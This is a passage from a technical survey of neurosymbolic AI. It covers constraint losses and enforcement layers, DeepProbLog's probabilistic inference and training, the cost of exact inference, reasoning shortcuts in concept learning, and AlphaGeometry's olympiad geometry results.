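These are large improvements, especially since the share of correct individual outputs, such as single edges, fell slightly in both tasks. But 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were still invalid. The researchers deliberately used simple networks, and a stronger one might break the rules less often. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) also found that the benefit depends heavily on the task. Semantic loss barely changed the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, but it added 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku, one of the most constrained tasks.

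*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for symbolic components in constraint problems, reports that purely neural solvers keep breaking rules on problems unlike their training data, and that extra computation when answering doesn't eliminate the violations. It recommends that researchers publish violation rates alongside accuracy. The sushi results show why accuracy isn't enough, since 72% of the individual outputs were right but only 55% of the rankings were valid.

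### Layers that enforce the rule

A system can exclude violations only if it keeps the rule after training. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) introduced an output layer that gives every forbidden combination a probability of zero for any input. In the simplest case, it takes the products from weighted model counting and divides each by their total. For the outputs 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2, the products for the three permitted answers are 0.252, 0.132 and 0.077, which add up to 0.461. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.55 for "cat", 0.29 for "dog" and 0.17 for "horse". The layer therefore answers "cat", whereas a cut-off at 0.5 gave no answer.

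The drawback is that the system has to evaluate the circuit for every input, and some rules have no circuit of a manageable size. Sinha and colleagues describe CCN+ as a layer that makes a network's outputs satisfy propositional constraints. It has a different drawback: according to *Casper* (2026), which presents a competing layer, CCN+ needs a separate yes-or-no variable for every value an output can take. A sudoku grid has 81 cells with nine possible digits each, so CCN+ would need 729 variables to represent it.

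Other layers handle numerical rules. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer of 2025, as *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes it, goes through the outputs in a fixed order and moves any that is out of bounds to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a machine's shutdown temperature must be at least as high as its alarm temperature, and a network outputs 60 for the alarm and 58 for the shutdown. If the alarm comes first in the order, the layer raises the shutdown temperature to 60, even if the alarm temperature was wrong. *DisjunctiveNet* instead looks for the permitted set of values closest to the network's whole output. Its rules can also vary with the input, as the path task requires, because each case has its own start and destination. An earlier design, MultiplexNet, could enforce only rules that are the same for every input.

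*Casper* also moves outputs to permitted values, and its developers say that it guarantees compliance and can handle large problems. It solved 66% of sudoku boards, while the strongest unconstrained method that could handle problems of that size solved 25%. If the guarantee holds, the other 34% obeyed the stated rules but were still wrong. Such a layer can rule out impossible answers, but the network still has to choose among the possible ones.

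A guarantee that outputs follow a rule is also only as reliable as the rule itself. *Position* recommends symbolic enforcement where the constraints are explicit, checking them takes little computation, and violations have serious consequences. Routes and timetables fit this description well. "All ravens are black" is a poor rule to enforce because white ravens exist. A network trained with the rule as a penalty can still predict a white raven if the picture is clear enough, whereas a layer that enforced the rule would have to change either the predicted species or the predicted colour.

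## A neural network inside a logic program: DeepProbLog

A penalty such as semantic loss uses logic only during training, while DeepProbLog also uses it to answer questions. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends ProbLog, an existing language for logic programs with probabilities, with one feature, the neural predicate. The resulting language resembles Tirri's expert system, but Tirri's engine treated a network's answer as certain, whereas DeepProbLog carries the network's probability through the whole deduction. This also makes it possible to correct the network by propagating an error in the final answer back through the deduction.

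### From probabilities to an answer

In ProbLog, facts can have probabilities. In one example, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2. Either sets off an alarm, which Mary has a 0.5 chance of hearing, and she calls if she hears it. ProbLog finds the probability of a call by weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of every combination of facts in which Mary calls. The result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.14. Using 0.1 + 0.2 as the probability of an alarm would give 0.15, because the sum counts the case with both a burglary and an earthquake twice.

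A neural predicate gets its probabilities from a network. The standard example is a two-line program that adds two handwritten digits. The first line declares that a classifier with ten outputs supplies the probability that an image shows a given digit. The second defines the sum of two images as the sum of the digits they show.

Suppose the classifier gives image one probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and gives image two 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. To find the probability that the sum is 2, DeepProbLog goes through four steps:

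1. It works backwards from the question and writes out each instance of the rule that could make the answer true. This step, called grounding, leaves 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0, and drops the digits 3 to 9.
2. It runs the classifier on both images and attaches the outputs to statements such as "image one shows 1".
3. It compiles the grounded rules into an arithmetic circuit, the kind that semantic loss uses. For Mary's alarm, compiling would replace "burglary or earthquake" with alternatives that exclude each other, such as "burglary" and "earthquake but no burglary". The three digit pairs exclude each other already.
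4. It evaluates the circuit: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.59.

The circuit's structure depends on the sum, not on the images. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues explain in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) that the system therefore needs only 19 circuits for this task, one for each sum from 0 to 18, however many pairs of images it trains on.

### Learning digits from their sums

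The training data consist of pairs of images and their sums, and nobody labels the individual digits. If the label for our pair is 2, the loss is −ln 0.59, or about 0.53, and training tries to raise the 0.59. The circuit computes how much each classifier output would help. The probability that image one shows 1 is multiplied by 0.7 in the sum, so raising it by 0.01 adds 0.007. For the digits 0 and 2 the multipliers are 0.1 and 0.2. Backpropagation then takes over inside the classifier. For any weight θ, the chain rule gives

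dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σ (dP/dpᵢ × dpᵢ/dθ),

where L is the loss, P is the 0.59 and the pᵢ are the classifier's outputs. The logic supplies dP/dpᵢ without needing to know anything about the network's weights.

All three multipliers are positive, but the outputs have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The classifier computes a score for each digit and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, so the push on each score equals the digit's share of the 0.59 minus its current probability.

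| Digit in image one | Current probability | Contribution to 0.59 | Share of 0.59 | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.017 | −0.083 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.949 | +0.149 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.034 | −0.066 |

The share is the probability of the digit given that the sum is 2, so the label on the sum works like an uncertain label on the digit, here "95% likely to be a 1".

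An untrained classifier gives every digit a probability of about 0.1, so at first a sum of 2 only narrows each image to 0, 1 or 2. A sum of 0 or 18 is more informative, because both digits must be 0 in the first case and 9 in the second. Once the classifier recognizes zeros, it can learn to recognize ones from pairs that contain a zero and sum to 1. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026), a later implementation of the same task, reached about 97% accuracy on single digits after training only on sums. Taken together, the sums determine the digits, but with some other rules a network can satisfy every label using the wrong digits, which is the subject of the next section.

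A loosely coupled system would pick the most likely digit for each image and pass both to an ordinary adding program. For our pair, it would pick 1 and 1 and answer 2. Suppose the label is 3. Raising the probability of a 2 in image one from 0.1 to 0.11 would still leave the answer at 2. Because small changes like this don't affect the answer, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for correcting the classifier. DeepProbLog instead computes the probability of a 3 as 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.15. The digit 2 in image one accounts for 0.07 of this, or 47%, so training raises its probability strongly.

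The coupling doesn't have to use gradients, though. *EM-NeSy* (2026) applies expectation maximization, which alternates between computing the shares and training the classifier on them as if they were labels. It never differentiates through the logic, yet with exact inference it matched the accuracy of the gradient method, trained faster and used less memory. This can work because, as the table above shows, the shares contain all the information that the gradient would have given the classifier. The loosely coupled version, by contrast, has no graded information about the digits it didn't choose.

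### Comparison with a purely neural system

In the 2018 experiments, the main baseline was an image network that took both pictures and chose one of the 19 sums. Manhaeve and colleagues found that DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. A second baseline, which processed the two images with shared layers, did better than the first but still worse than DeepProbLog. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on single digits and, after a small change to the program, tested it on three-digit numbers. Its accuracy was somewhat lower, as expected when six digits have to be right instead of two. The baseline could not handle numbers of varying length.

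The 2019 paper gives accuracies for several sizes of training set.

| Numbers to add | Training examples | Neural baseline | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One digit each | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two digits each | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two digits each | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

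Manhaeve and colleagues also put the classifier trained on single-digit sums into the two-digit program without further training. It scored 93.4%, not significantly different from the 95.2% after training on two-digit numbers. Both scores are close to the maximum, because a classifier that reads 99% of digits correctly would get all four digits right only 96% of the time.

The baseline had to learn to read and to add, while DeepProbLog was given addition in its program. The gap between them therefore measures how much correct knowledge helps, and is weak evidence of which system is better at learning arithmetic. The knowledge helped most when data were scarce, but it didn't make training reliable. With 300 examples, DeepProbLog's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between runs.

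A DeepProbLog program can also model errors in its training labels. When the researchers replaced 80% of the sums used as labels with random numbers, the baseline scored 9% and the ordinary DeepProbLog program scored 46%. A version of the program that allowed for random labels and learned how common they were scored 73%. It estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random.

The network inside a program can also learn tasks other than image recognition. In another experiment, the program specified the bubble sort procedure but left a network to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 perfectly. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, scored 21% on lists of 64 after training on lists of four.

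### Why exact inference becomes expensive

Two digits can add up to 13 in six ways, and two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways. Each further digit multiplies the possibilities by about ten. DeepProbLog's program for longer numbers first assembles each whole number and then adds the two, so grounding must list all these pairs. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) reports circuits with 776 nodes for one digit, 12,660 for two and just over a million for three. *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) found that DeepProbLog's time per answer grew about a hundredfold with each digit, and that it timed out at four.

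Weighted model counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and no known method is fast for all formulas. Compiling the formula into a circuit doesn't remove the difficulty, because the circuit may be exponentially larger. Even for single digits, grounding and compiling took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 seconds for running the network and circuit.

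*On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) extends this to training. It proves that computing the gradient is also intractable in general, but that estimating it becomes tractable as training proceeds. It also presents an estimator with a strong guarantee of accuracy that needs only a constant number of samples, drawn from the assignments that satisfy the formula.

Addition itself is easier than these results suggest, because a program can work column by column, as people do on paper, and pass along only the probabilities of the carry. Each column has 100 digit pairs and two possible carries from the column before, so adding 15-digit numbers requires at most 3,000 cases, and the result is still exact. Van Krieken and colleagues had estimated that exact inference would have to go through about 10¹⁵ options. *EM-NeSy* uses this kind of structure through belief propagation,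 which passes probabilities between neighbouring parts of a problem, and it handled 100-digit numbers exactly. The exact version of *DeepProofLog* (2025), which stores and reuses partial results, was about as accurate as other exact systems and trained much more efficiently.

Success on long additions is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle problems without such a convenient structure. Sudoku is a better test because each cell's value restricts the values of the others in its row, column and block.

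### Faster circuits

KLay speeds up circuit evaluation while keeping it exact. A circuit's links are irregular, so earlier systems usually evaluated it one node at a time, which makes poor use of graphics processors (GPUs). KLay merges duplicate nodes and sorts the nodes into layers, each of which depends only on the one before, so a GPU can compute a whole layer at once. Maene and colleagues timed one pass through the training data for digit addition.

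| System | One digit each | Two digits each | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 242 s | 323 s | Yes |
| Scallop, keeping three proofs | 52 s | 601 s | No |
| KLay on an ordinary processor | 2.1 s | 2.1 s | Yes |
| KLay on a GPU | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | Yes |

Part of the gain comes from processing many examples together, which the other two systems could not do. On a harder task, finding a route across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft, the circuit had over a million nodes. Evaluating it node by node on a CPU took 11.5 seconds per batch of 128 examples, while KLay took 1.6 milliseconds on a GPU. The neural network took 2.8 milliseconds, so the circuit was no longer the slower part. KLay still needs a compiled circuit, so it can't help when the circuit is too large to build.

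### Keeping only the best proofs

*Scallop* (2023) introduces a language based on Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog, the language that underlies ProbLog. Scallop can reduce computation by keeping only the k most likely proofs of an answer. In our example, a proof is one way of making 2. With k = 1, Scallop would keep only 1 + 1 and compute 0.56 instead of 0.59. With k = 2, it would compute 0.58.

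The approximation is much worse before the classifier has learned anything. Ten digit pairs add up to 9, and at first each has a probability of about 0.01. Keeping only three of them gives a total of 0.03 instead of 0.10, and training then favours the digits in those three, although nothing in the image supports them. Van Krieken and colleagues report that keeping only k proofs significantly reduces performance, and that the best proofs are hard to find while the classifier is uncertain.

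The time Scallop saves depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues found that Scallop took 6.5 milliseconds per training example for single-digit addition, slightly more than DeepProbLog's 5.8. For deciding whether a picture had a red shape above a blue circle, Scallop took 13 milliseconds and DeepProbLog took 755. Scallop's efficient implementation in Rust probably explains some of this difference. *Lobster* (2025) moves Scallop programs to GPUs and trains them 1.2 to 16 times faster with identical results.

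### Replacing the circuit with a second network

A-NeSI replaces the circuit with a second network trained to predict the sum from the classifier's probabilities. The system generates training data for this network with little computation by drawing random digit probabilities, sampling digits from them, and adding the digits with an ordinary program. The classifier then learns from gradients that pass through the second network. The second network predicts the sum one digit at a time, so it doesn't need a separate output for each of the about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums for 15-digit numbers.

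With this method, van Krieken and colleagues trained a classifier on sums of 15-digit numbers. After training, picking the most likely digits and adding them gave the right sum 76% of the time, about what a classifier with 99% accuracy per digit would achieve on 30 digits. This works well after training even though it is useless for training, so a system can be tightly coupled while it learns and loosely coupled when it runs. The second network's predictions were right only 55% of the time at this length, although they had been as accurate as adding the digits for one- and two-digit numbers.

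A-NeSI doesn't guarantee any limit on the size of its errors, because its gradients are only as accurate as the second network. On Warcraft maps of 30 × 30 squares, it found the shortest weighted path in 17% of cases. Combining it with gradient estimates from random trials, which are noisy but right on average, raised the average to 68%, though six of the ten runs scored above 93% and the other four stayed near 25%. A-NeSI also depends on which random probabilities the second network is trained on. When the researchers used only those that came up in training on real images, accuracy on 15-digit numbers fell to almost zero. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) lists the need to choose this distribution as a significant limitation.

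### Choosing how much exactness to give up

*DPNL* (2026) adapts DPLL, a classic search procedure for logical formulas, and lets the user trade accuracy for speed. It can run to the end, stop once its error is within a chosen tolerance, or stop early with its best estimate so far. For four-digit numbers, the symbolic part took 6.1 seconds per example in exact mode, 0.67 with a tolerance and 0.27 when stopped early. Both approximate modes had accuracy within one percentage point of exact mode. In the same tests, DeepProbLog could not finish with three-digit numbers, and exact Scallop timed out with two-digit numbers.

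*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues that the difficulty of exact inference does not mean that neurosymbolic systems in general cannot scale. It cites protein design, where approximate training has handled samples with several thousand interacting amino acids. The results on addition support a more modest version of this argument, because one exact method could not handle four-digit numbers while another easily handled numbers with 100 digits. Developers still have to find a method that suits their problem, and there may not be one that is both exact and fast.

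For very long additions, the classifier's errors limit accuracy. The experiments in *Casper* go up to numbers of 256 digits, and a classifier that reads 99% of digits correctly would read all 512 digits of two 256-digit numbers correctly only 0.6% of the time.

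## Right answers from wrong concepts: reasoning shortcuts

DeepProbLog's classifier learned to recognize single digits from their sums alone, but other rules leave more room for error. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and a network checks each dashcam image for both. The training labels record only whether the car should have stopped. A network that reports a red light whenever a pedestrian appears will still match every label, because either condition is enough for "stop".

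In a reasoning shortcut, a system gives correct answers using concepts that don't mean what they are supposed to mean. Accuracy on test images doesn't reveal the shortcut, and training on more images with the same kind of label may not remove it.

Training can reinforce an early confusion. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and a half-trained network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3 and "red light" 0.6. Either concept is enough for "stop", so the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72. Raising "pedestrian" by 0.01 adds 0.004, while raising "red light" by 0.01 adds 0.007. Training therefore raises the probability of "red light" more, even though it is the wrong concept, because "red light" already has the higher probability.

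### Counting the mappings

A formal definition by Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, makes it possible to count shortcuts. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into a label. The network fits the training labels perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data.

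The intended solution is α(g) = g. Any other mapping that meets the condition is a shortcut.

The driving example has four combinations: neither, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network has to predict it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the network can predict any of the three for each of them. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another maps all three combinations to "red light only". All 27 mappings fit the training labels equally well, even with unlimited images of every combination. If a stop sign became a third reason to stop, seven combinations would share the "stop" label, and the number of mappings would rise to 7⁷, or 823,543.

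Digit addition avoids reasoning shortcuts if the same network reads each image separately. Two 4s add up to 8, so a network that read every 4 as some other digit would get this sum wrong. Parity, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, allows shortcuts even then, because a network that reads every 0 as 1 and vice versa always gets the parity right. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count 16 mappings from true to predicted bits that always give the right parity when a network reads both bits together, and two when it reads them separately.

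### Altered sums and driving scenes

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues first tested digit addition with all 100 pairs of digits and had one network read both images together. Among runs that fit the labels almost perfectly, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the models trained with semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned a shortcut. When the network read each image separately, none of the models did.

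The researchers then cut the training data to 16 pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Reading the digits separately no longer prevented shortcuts, because a system could now mistake even digits for odd ones, or odd for even, and still get the right sum. For example, it could read 4 + 8 as 3 + 9 and still answer 12. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms, on a scale from 0 to 100.

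| System | Sums | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so scores this close to zero mean that the networks consistently classify each digit as a different digit.

BDD-OIA, a more realistic test, consists of dashcam images with labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on the action labels, with and without two remedies. One was to train on the concept labels as well, and the other was to add an entropy penalty, which encourages the network to use all values of each concept about equally often.

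| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Shortcuts explain only part of the low concept score of 39.4. With concept labels, the network still scored only about 60, so the lack of labels accounts for roughly 21 of the 61 missing points. Much of the rest probably comes from difficult images and faulty annotations, which were especially poor for left turns. The definition of a shortcut also assumes a perfect fit, and an action score of 71 is far from that. DeepProbLog's predictions are better evidence of shortcuts, because for some actions it predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

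### Reusing the concepts under a new rule

A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops when it should, as long as the rule is to stop for both. But if someone installs the trained network in an autonomous ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would treat a pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. Their benchmark, rsbench, contains eight arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with known shortcuts. One of them, SDD-OIA, replaces dashcam images with computer-generated traffic scenes so that researchers can control which concepts appear together. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model under the ordinary traffic rules and then tested them under the emergency rule.

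| Model | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network built on CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and combines them with learned weights instead of given rules. The one tested had concept labels for about 700 examples, which explains its higher concept score. CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, had the lowest concept score, but its performance dropped the least under the new rule.

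Concepts may still matter for reuse. The plain network and the CLIP network have no outputs for named concepts, so the researchers had to recover the concepts from internal activity, using a method that adds noise. CLIP may therefore distinguish pedestrians from lights better than its score suggests. Neither network has an explicit rule that someone could replace, so the comparison with DeepProbLog is less direct. On a task about patterns of coloured shapes, the CLIP network scored 99 on the answers and 32 on the concepts. Pretraining thus improved the answers without measurably improving the concepts.

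Developers can check some tasks for shortcuts before training. The countrss tool in rsbench writes the conditions on the mapping α as a logical formula and counts its solutions. For the parity of three bits, it finds 24 mappings, including the intended one, that fit all eight combinations. With only one training example, the number rises to 192. The tool counts only mappings in which each reported concept depends on a single true concept, so it misses some of the ways an unrestricted network can go wrong.

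### What each remedy requires

The driving rule shows how differently the remedies work. If each remedy does its job perfectly, this many of the 27 mappings remain:

| Remedy | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Reconstruction: the network must report different combinations differently | 6 |
| A second task: sound the horn if there is a pedestrian | 4 |
| Concept labels for images with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 |
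| Separate processing: each detector responds only to its own kind of object | 1 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but people have to supply them. In the worst case, the labels have to cover every combination of concepts, which means about two million combinations for 21 yes-or-no concepts. On BDD-OIA, concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. On the even and odd digits, DeepProbLog's digit score stayed at 0.1 with concept labels alone, but rose to 88 when the entropy penalty was added and to 96 when reconstruction was added too.

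Pretrained models could provide the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2025 overview that such models can misjudge even basic concepts, which would add errors to the training data. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by using a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes. The network assigns a new image to the concept whose prototype is most similar. This works only if images of the same concept end up close together in the network's internal representation.

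**Training on several tasks at once** requires a well-chosen second task and labels for it. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested this approach on three systems, using only three pairs of digits. The systems' digit scores were about zero when they learned only sums, between 38 and 78 when they learned only products, and at least 98 when they learned both.

The choice of examples still matters. If a training set has just two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, a network that reads every 4 as 5 and every 5 as 4 gets the right sums and products, because order affects neither. The 2025 overview uses this training set and claims that sums and products together leave only the intended reading, but the swapped reading also fits. Adding the pair 4 and 3 would expose the error, since the network would give the sum as 8 instead of 7.

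**Reconstruction** needs no extra labels. A second network has to redraw the input from the first network's predicted concepts and some information about style, which is difficult if the first network predicts the same concept for two different digits. Reconstruction doesn't prevent a consistent swap, because the second network can learn to draw a pedestrian for "red light". On the even and odd digits, reconstruction alone left all the digit scores near zero and reduced Logic Tensor Networks' score on sums from 98 to 76.

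**Separate processing** needs no labels either, and it eliminated shortcuts when the training data included all pairs of digits. But the digits were already separate images, and a traffic scene would first have to be divided into pedestrians and lights. That would take something like a detector that responds only to pedestrians, which is much of what training was supposed to produce. Even when objects are already separated, a network that has seen only some combinations of colour and shape can confuse one colour with another and one shape with another. Bortolotti and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes blue cones for red pyramids.

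Sometimes developers can add a rule instead, such as one that makes red and green lights mutually exclusive. A network that correctly recognizes green lights can then no longer report a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one. This doesn't help with digit addition, where any extra rule would change the task.

According to the overview's table of results, researchers have tried four remedies on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none prevented all shortcuts.

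### Ensembles that report uncertainty

If the data can't determine which concept is right, a system can at least indicate its uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) recommends spreading probability equally over the concepts that the data cannot distinguish. For the image of a pedestrian, "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both" would each get a probability of one third, so the total probability would be two thirds for a pedestrian and two thirds for a red light.

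A single DeepProbLog model usually cannot represent this, because it treats the concepts in an image as independent. If it gives each of the two concepts a probability of two thirds, the chance that neither is present is one in nine, so "stop" gets a probability of only 0.89. To reach 1, the model has to give at least one of the concepts a probability of 1. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also identifies this independence assumption as an obstacle to recognizing shortcuts.

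An ensemble, which averages the concept predictions of several models, can show which concepts are uncertain. If one model confidently predicts a pedestrian and another a red light, both output "stop", but the average is split between the two concepts. A method called BEARS trains the models to differ from one another, so that they are more likely to learn different shortcuts. It needs no concept labels, but it requires training several models. It doesn't correct the concepts, though it can show people which ones to label first. Even when the models agree on a concept, it may be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

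### What a readable derivation explains

When the car stops for a pedestrian, its derivation might read "there is a red light; if there is a red light, stop; therefore stop". The logic is valid and the conclusion is correct, but the stated reason is false. A readable derivation explains an answer only if its concepts refer to the right things. Similarly, a formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians shows only that it stops whenever the network's "pedestrian" output is active, whatever that output detects.

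KBANN's unit for "above 60 and rising" could similarly keep its name after training changed its meaning. But KBANN's inputs were known facts, such as the letters of a DNA sequence. The problem is more serious when a network must produce the basic facts from images and no one checks them.

Shortcuts can therefore affect DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks whenever the intermediate concepts are unlabeled. They also affect abductive learning, which infers concepts that would explain the correct answer, then trains the network on them. When the network's concept predictions are certain, all these systems draw the same conclusions from the same rules, so mappings like the 26 above are shortcuts for all of them.

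The design can still influence which solution training finds. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and conclude that how symbolic knowledge is coupled to learning is critical for avoiding shortcuts. The 2023 results also suggest this. With concept labels and the entropy penalty, digit scores were 99 for Logic Tensor Networks, 88 for DeepProbLog and 42 for semantic loss.

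Shortcuts do little harm if users need only correct answers that obey the rules and the task stays the same. They don't arise when the rule applies directly to labelled outputs, as in the sushi rankings, because there are no unlabelled concepts in between. Logic engines that receive their facts from a reliable database and proof checkers that work on formal statements don't have to process images, so they can't misinterpret them. However, a mistranslation into the formal language can also lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

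## A language model that guides a deduction engine: AlphaGeometry

In AlphaGeometry, a neural network suggests new points for a diagram, and a symbolic engine does all the deduction. The network receives each problem as formal statements about points and lines, so it doesn't have to interpret images. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed the system at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. They tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students.

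### The loop on one theorem

A simple example is the theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal (AB = AC), the angles at B and C are equal too. The two modules take turns:

1. The deduction engine starts from AB = AC and applies its rules until they produce nothing new. Suppose it hasn't reached the goal.
2. The language model reads the problem and proposes an auxiliary point, D, the midpoint of BC.
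3. The engine tries again. It now knows that BD = DC, and AD belongs to both triangle ABD and triangle ACD. The triangles have three equal sides, so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. These are the angles in the theorem, because D lies on BC.

If the engine had failed again, the model would have proposed another point.

The real engine could prove this theorem without the point D because the theorem was already one of AlphaGeometry's built-in rules, as Newclid's *Rules*, the rule list of an open-source successor, shows. Harder problems do need new points, and *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that purely symbolic deduction cannot introduce them. Choosing which points to add is difficult because a diagram allows infinitely many.

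The engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules, such as "if E and F are the midpoints of AB and AC, then EF is parallel to BC". The other treats statements about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. For example, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d it deduces that b = d, since both lie halfway between a and c. Each part passes its results to the other until neither produces anything new, which takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

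### Training data from random diagrams

Very few human geometry proofs are written in a language that a machine can check, so Trinh and colleagues used the deduction engine to produce training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine derived what it could from each. A program then traced every conclusion back to the premises that its proof needed.

Suppose a random diagram contains an isosceles triangle ABC and the midpoint D of BC, and the engine uses D to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The conclusion involves only A, B and C, which can be drawn without D, so the program moves D from the premises to the proof. In the resulting exercise, the solver has to add D, which the engine was given in the original diagram.

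After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs used auxiliary points. They found none of their olympiad test problems in this set. They trained a small transformer with 151 million weights to predict the text of all the proofs, then trained it further on the 9 million that used auxiliary points.

AlphaGeometry is a functional hybrid, since its language model and deduction engine each work in their own form. They take turns, as in coprocessing, but the model assists a symbolic search in which only the engine can establish a fact or complete a proof. No gradient passes through the engine, whereas DeepProbLog propagates errors back through its deductions. AlphaGeometry's engine influences the model only through the training examples, which show what the engine can deduce without help.

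### Thirty olympiad problems

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards that its formal language could express. The table lists each version's engine, its source of new points, and the number of problems it solved.

| Source of new points | Geometric rules only | Rules and algebra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 14 |
| Hand-written heuristics | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-4, a general language model | Not tested | 15 |
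| AlphaGeometry's trained model | Not tested | 25 |

GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs. Wu's method, an older algebraic technique, solved ten. An average IMO gold medallist would have solved 25.9, counting partial marks as fractions of a problem. People had to translate the problems for AlphaGeometry, while contestants read them in ordinary language.

The score of 25 is probably one too high. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, found that a step in one of the published proofs assumes without proof that three points lie on a line.

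Adding algebra doubled the number of problems the engine could solve alone. It also made new points more useful, since the same heuristics helped the engine solve two more problems without algebra and four more with it. The trained model helped it solve 11 more, compared with one more for GPT-4, so specialized training mattered more than general knowledge of language.

Trinh and colleagues then weakened the system in several ways:

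| Change | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| No extra training on proofs with auxiliary points | 23 |
| Training only on proofs with auxiliary points | 21 |
| 20% of the training data | 21 |
| 8 partial solutions kept at each step of the search, not 512 | 21 |
| At most 2 rounds of new points, not 16 | 21 |

The third row suggests that the model chooses better points when it has also learned what the engine can prove without them. All the weakened versions still beat the heuristics. On a larger set of 231 problems, many of them easier, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the heuristics 92.2%, so the model's advantage was larger on hard problems.

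### What changed in AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved every part of the system in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. They tested it on all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which became 50 problems after translation.

| System | The original 30 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
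| New engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

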